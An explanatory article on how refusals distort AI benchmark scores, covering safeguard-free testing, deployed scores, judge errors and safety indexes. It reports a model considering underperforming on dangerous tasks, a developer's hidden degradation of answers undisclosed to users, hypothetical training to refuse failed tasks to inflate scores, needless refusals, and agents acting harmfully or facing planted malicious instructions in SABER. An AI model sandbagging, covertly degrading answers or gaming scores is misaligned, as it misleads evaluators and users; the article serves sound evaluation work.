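Lifting the filter leaves the refusals the model learned in training, which is why Model A still refuses four tasks. Developers can go further by testing a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without the training that teaches it to refuse. Anthropic used one for its tests of biological and chemical weapons risk. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this didn't change its conclusions much. The helpful-only version was also an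 earlier stage of the model, and Anthropic assumed, without comparing them directly, that it was about as capable as the finished one. Testing without safeguards therefore narrows the range a lot but doesn't always give an exact figure.

Few people can run such tests on closed models. In June, Anthropic was preparing to extend Mythos 5 access to vetted biologists. It also lets outside evaluators test versions with or without safety training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer whose outside testers included the UK AISI and the US CAISI. At least one tester could use the model with its safety filters disabled, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without a filter.

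An evaluator without such access has to rely on the developer's own score, and the developer has a reason to report a high one. A government institute or another vetted tester could check the score by running a random sample of the refused tasks, and could then publish only the number solved. That would help leaderboard readers without giving attackers any of the answers.

### What customers receive

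A score without safeguards describes a product that most people can't buy, so it makes sense to publish the deployed score too. A hospital choosing between two assistants needs to know if one of them will decline a fifth of its questions, even if that assistant could have answered them. Some readers may reasonably look at the deployed score first. But it shouldn't be published alone, because without a fallback it counts each refusal as a zero. If it becomes the only ranking, the developer has the same reason as before to cut refusals.

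Where the figures appear may matter as much as whether they appear at all, as it did with college rankings. A leaderboard could let readers rank models by capability or by the results they would get with refusals counted, and show the refusal rate next to each score.

Customers also need the deployed score for their own kind of work. A laboratory that studies zebrafish could use Fable 5.1 without running into the refusals that would make it almost useless to a virologist, and an average of their scores wouldn't show how well the model works for either of them. Refusals also differ in how much work they waste. In LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before the block. The customer loses that work as well as the answer, which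 is why LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback.

### The undisclosed limits on Claude Fable 5

All these figures depend on evaluators being able to recognise a refusal. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards made that impossible. If it detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure for training large models, the model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse and didn't notify the user.

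Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed, in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that they would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its rule against building competing models.

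Researchers and policy experts, some of whom usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research.

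Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and promised that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The revised system card, dated June 11, records the change.

The limits could matter for benchmarks despite the 0.03% figure, because a test of AI research could consist almost entirely of the requests they targeted. Suppose a test has 50 tasks on building training systems, and the model would normally solve 30. If the hidden limits cut that to 15, the evaluator would record no refusals, an answered-only score of 30%, and a range of capability from 30% to 30%. The evaluator could not tell from the results that all three figures were wrong about the model's skill. Anthropic says early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which an evaluator would naturally have taken for a lack of ability.

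The policy also cast doubt on results it may never have affected, such as Fable 5's score on Agents' Last Exam. The evaluators could have ruled out hidden limits only by testing a version of the model without them.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so making one robust takes time, while it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible replacement, so making refusals countable may have added some needless ones. Still, a needless refusal that the user can see seems better than a bad answer that the user trusts, and Anthropic came to the same view.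 Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

A developer that needs a hidden safeguard could still give vetted evaluators a log after the test showing when the safeguard acted. Attackers would learn nothing from the log, and the evaluators could count the affected tasks as refusals.

### When judges mislabel responses

Evaluators often use another language model to identify refusals, but automated judges can be very inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that decides whether an attack has got past a model's safeguards. When they gave it responses to ordinary, harmless prompts, it reported a successful attack in 61% to 70% of cases. They also documented twelve defects in their own testing setup, six of which made the models look safer than they were.

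When a judge confuses refusals with failures, some figures change more than others. Model A attempted 80 tasks and failed 20 of them. If the judge mistakes five of those failures for refusals, the answered-only score rises from 75% to 80% (60 of 75), and the range of capability widens from 60–80 to 60–85. The deployed score without a fallback stays at 60%, because failures and refusals both score zero. If the judge instead counts the four model refusals as failures, the answered-only score falls to about 71%, and the range wrongly narrows to 60–76.

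Evaluators can check a random sample of the automated judge's refusal labels by hand and publish how often the human and the judge disagreed. If people disagreed with 5% of the judge's labels, readers would know not to trust a two-point difference in refusal rates. TAIRC recommends that people review borderline cases without seeing the judge's verdict, and that evaluators record disagreements instead of forcing an answer. Human reviewers also disagree with each other about which requests deserve a refusal, so the sample is a better measure of how often the judge agrees with people than of how often it is correct.

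### When the refusal figures become targets

Publishing refusals separately gives developers new scores to improve, and the easiest to exploit is the answered-only score, the percentage of attempted tasks that a model solves. Suppose Model A attempts 80 tasks and solves 60. If its developer then trains it to refuse the 20 it fails, supposedly for safety, its answered-only score rises from 75% to 100% with no change in skill.

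The other figures on the card would show this. The deployed score would still be 60%, the refusal rate would double to 40%, and the capability range would be 60% to 100%. If the new refusals extended to ordinary requests, the refusal rate for matched harmless requests would also rise. A leaderboard can therefore publish answered-only scores safely enough if it doesn't rank by them when refusal rates are high.

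Developers can also tune a model to handle a public set of harmful and harmless prompts perfectly without improving how it handles others. Keeping the prompts secret makes this harder. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on 78 models, keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in its Decision Index, a ranking of models that make simple decisions, from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming. In one test, it also words the "I don't know" option in ten different ways, which should stop a model from learning to recognise one phrase. Evaluators could vary the wording of matched requests in the same way.

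If evaluators keep their prompts private, outsiders can't check whether the "harmless" ones are really harmless, and OR-Bench showed how easily harmful prompts can slip into such a set. Evaluators also have to send their prompts to the developer to test a closed model, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index, which ranks models by a single score covering both harmful and harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index as a combination of five evaluations. Four adapt public tests, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and the fifth checks whether refusals hold when someone uses common tricks to get around them. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests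 it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

The Safety Index corrects a weakness of capability leaderboards, where removing a needed refusal can never lower a model's score. Suppose that refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. Model A refuses 92% of the harmful requests and answers 86% of the harmless ones, so it scores (2 × 92 + 86) / 3 = 90. If its developer loosens the model's filter to gain points on a hacking benchmark, it might refuse 84% of the harmful requests and answer 96% of the harmless ones, for a score of 88. It would do better on the hacking benchmark but worse on the Safety Index, and buyers could see both results from the same evaluation company. Artificial Analysis also plots the index against its measure of models' intelligence.

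A single number still hides a lot. With the same invented weights, these two models tie.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 99% | 60% | 86 | 0.59 |
| Model Q | 81% | 96% | 86 | 0.77 |

Suppose a score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving the first twice the weight. Model P helps with one harmful request in 100 and refuses 40 harmless ones in 100. Model Q helps with 19 and refuses four. Both score 86, although a company running a service for schoolchildren might want P and a software company would almost certainly want Q. The same average gives 67 points to a model that refuses everything and 33 to one that refuses nothing, whereas Youden's J gives both zero. A harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either part is zero, would remove the reward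 for refusing everything.

TAIRC argues for replacing the average with separate limits, with a hard limit on severely harmful answers and a different tolerance for needless refusals. A model then can't make up for helping with a weapon by answering many more questions about cooking. But someone has to choose the limits, and a list of passes and failures attracts less attention than a ranking. The Safety Index could get most of the benefit by printing its two components beside the total.

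The Safety Index also covers only part of the problem with benchmarks. Its first version concentrates on harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes its labels easier to defend, but refusals lower capability scores mostly in the disputed areas, such as research virology and authorised hacking. A model could score very well on the index and still refuse half of a biology benchmark.

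Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with the filters on, and runs open-weight models itself without any filter. This method matches what an attacker could use, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. It is less useful to customers who plan to run an open-weight model behind a filter, because their product may be safer than the ranking suggests.

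Some of the companies that helped choose the harms develop models themselves. NVIDIA and Microsoft developed the list of risks with Artificial Analysis, and the supporters included Nous Research, the developer of Hermes 4. Broad support makes developers more likely to accept the result, but the developers being ranked also have an interest in which harms count.

### What safety benchmarks tend to leave out

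The Safety Index shares some limitations with most tests of its kind. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. In the 174 that made no such distinction, an answer that helps with a prank can lower a model's score as much as one that helps with a nerve agent. Of all 210 benchmarks, 81% tested only known risks with prepared prompts, and just 34% stated which risks they covered.

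Yu and colleagues warn against treating a refusal rate as a measure of harm, because harm also depends on how often people make dangerous requests. If a model answers 8% of harmful requests, it gives eight harmful answers per million requests on a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, and 80 on a service where one in 1,000 is. They calculate that systems with similar benchmark results can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed. They recommend calling the benchmark figure an observed frequency, not a probability. The "92% refused" on Model A's card therefore describes 100 particular prompts and is only a rough guide to what would happen in use.

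### Refusals when a safe way exists

AI agents should often neither refuse a request nor do exactly what the user asked. An agent told to free up disk space, for example, can delete the temporary files and leave the database alone. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) contains 716 tasks of this kind for coding agents. In some, the project files contain malicious instructions. Others offer a dangerous shortcut or include a warning in the files that the obvious action is unsafe. *SABER* checks what the agent did to the project as well as what it wrote.

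One benchmark gives credit for a refusal only if it was justified. If the agent refused a job it could have finished safely, the run is labeled "incapable", in the same category as a failed attempt. An agent therefore can't get a good safety score by refusing everything. We can work out what happened in all the runs from the rates published for each model.

| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
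|---|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 31.0% | 26.3% | 18.2% |
| Refused with good reason | 7.7% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Failed or refused needlessly | 14.5% | 17.6% | 26.1% |
| Did something harmful | 46.8% | 52.7% | 53.5% |

Hu and colleagues' main measure leaves out the third row so that models gain nothing by failing to act. DeepSeek-V3 did harm in 72.4% of the remaining runs, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.4, but across all runs the two did harm almost equally often. Leaving runs out of the denominator changes a safety score just as it changes a capability score, so a safety benchmark should publish both versions too.

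SABER's rule stops agents from earning credit for needless refusals, but it counts those refusals together with failures from lack of skill, as zero-scoring does on capability tests. A reader can't tell whether Opus 4.6's 14.5% comes mostly from excessive caution, which its developer might fix by adjusting the safeguards, or mostly from poor programming. The judge labels unnecessary refusals separately before they go into the combined category, so Hu and colleagues could publish the split without rerunning anything. They check a random 20% of the judge's labels against the run records.

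The split would also help show how much the result depends on the harness. When Hu and colleagues ran 100 of the tasks in three different harnesses, the average share of runs labelled incapable was 11.3% in one and more than 20% in the other two, but the share with a safe outcome was about 26% in all three.
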